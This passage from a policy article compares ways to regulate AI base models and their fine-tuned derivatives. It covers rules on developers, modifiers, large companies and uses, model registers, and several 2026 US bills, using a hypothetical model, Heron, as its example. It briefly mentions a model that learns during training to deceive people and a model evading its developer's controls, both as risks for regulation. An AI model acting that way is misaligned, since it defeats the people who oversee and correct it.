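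Their approach also avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered company would report at regular intervals whether any of its models, however made, had gained dangerous abilities. It would also report major decisions between those reports. The size of the company's budget would trigger these duties, so it couldn't escape them by keeping a model just below a compute threshold or by not looking for dangerous abilities.

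A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that this would be obvious in a small industry. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models made by smaller firms, and admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those.

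This is a serious gap for derivatives. Heron's developer might be covered, along with any fine-tuning service it ran, but the medical company, the games studio, the hobbyist and the start-up almost certainly would not be.

### Regulating uses

A fourth approach regulates what people do with AI. Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue that this suits general-purpose models better than rules about the models themselves. One model can write children's stories, legal documents and software, and each use has different risks. They call rules meant to cover every use "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because such rules have to rely on what the uses have in common, such as the model's size or compute, and officials can learn little about particular harms from that.

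Under a use-based rule, a medical regulator with expertise in the field would check the discharge software, whether or not the company had changed Heron's weights.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that users can't detect some of the most serious problems, such as a model that has learned during training to deceive people. They also warn that use-based rules can be very broad. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for many decisions involving AI. In their reading, a small business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the ad. This is partly a criticism of how the bill defined a decision, and a narrower law could avoid the problem. The objection about hidden faults is harder to address, because a hospital can test a model's discharge summaries without learning much about what else the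 model will do.

### What each design needs from a register

The four designs need different kinds of lists.

| Design | List it needs | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on upstream developers | Base models, and people barred from modifying them | Exact version, permitted changes, safety tests, past breaches |
| Duties on modifiers | Base models and the riskier derivatives | Parent's entry number, changes made, intended use, evidence of safety |
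| Duties on large companies | Companies | Linked companies, AI spending, responsible people, regular risk reports |
| Duties based on use | High-risk products | Supplier, purpose, place of use, and preferably the exact base model |

Duties on those who modify base models depend most on a register, because modifiers need to know whether the law covers the model they are changing. A law that regulates how AI is used could work without a register, but officials would struggle to find every product affected by a fault in a base model such as Heron.

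European food law makes products traceable without a central register. Each business has to know whom it bought a food from and which businesses it supplied. Under a similar rule for AI, officials could ask Heron's developer who its customers are, then ask the medical company which hospitals it supplies. This would work well for commercial sales but not for anonymous downloads.

### American bills in 2026

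California already has a law on the largest models, which covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes that the developer makes. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, so a company that adds a small amount of fine-tuning to someone else's frontier model would probably not qualify.

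The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would use the same threshold and also count major updates. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, developers would have to publish a machine-readable report when they deployed a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report would list the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Software could collect these reports into something like a public register, but publishing a report is not the same as getting permission to release a model.

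The FRONTIER Act's duties increase with company size. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, puts the large tier at more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. The figures for the very large tier are $5 billion and $10 billion. Spending on fine-tuning and modification counts towards the AI spending totals, according to the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*). The design resembles a mix of model-based and entity-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss.

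The bill's licences would go to the independent organisations that assess very large developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that six members of the House introduced the bill on 23 July and that it went to two committees. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

One of two other House bills from the summer would require developers of frontier models to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The other would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). That power resembles Hadfield's off-switch, though officials would still need a way to find copies outside the developer's control.

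In October, Politico published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require evaluators, not models, to register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the draft would have 72 hours to report it.

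The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Even if testers had strong evidence that Heron could help someone make a chemical poison, the government might not be able to block the model. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, includes chemical weapons.

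Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic’s draft bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible but said it would revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates. A high standard of proof protects developers from arbitrary bans, but officials may not be able to show that a harm is imminent until people already have the model.
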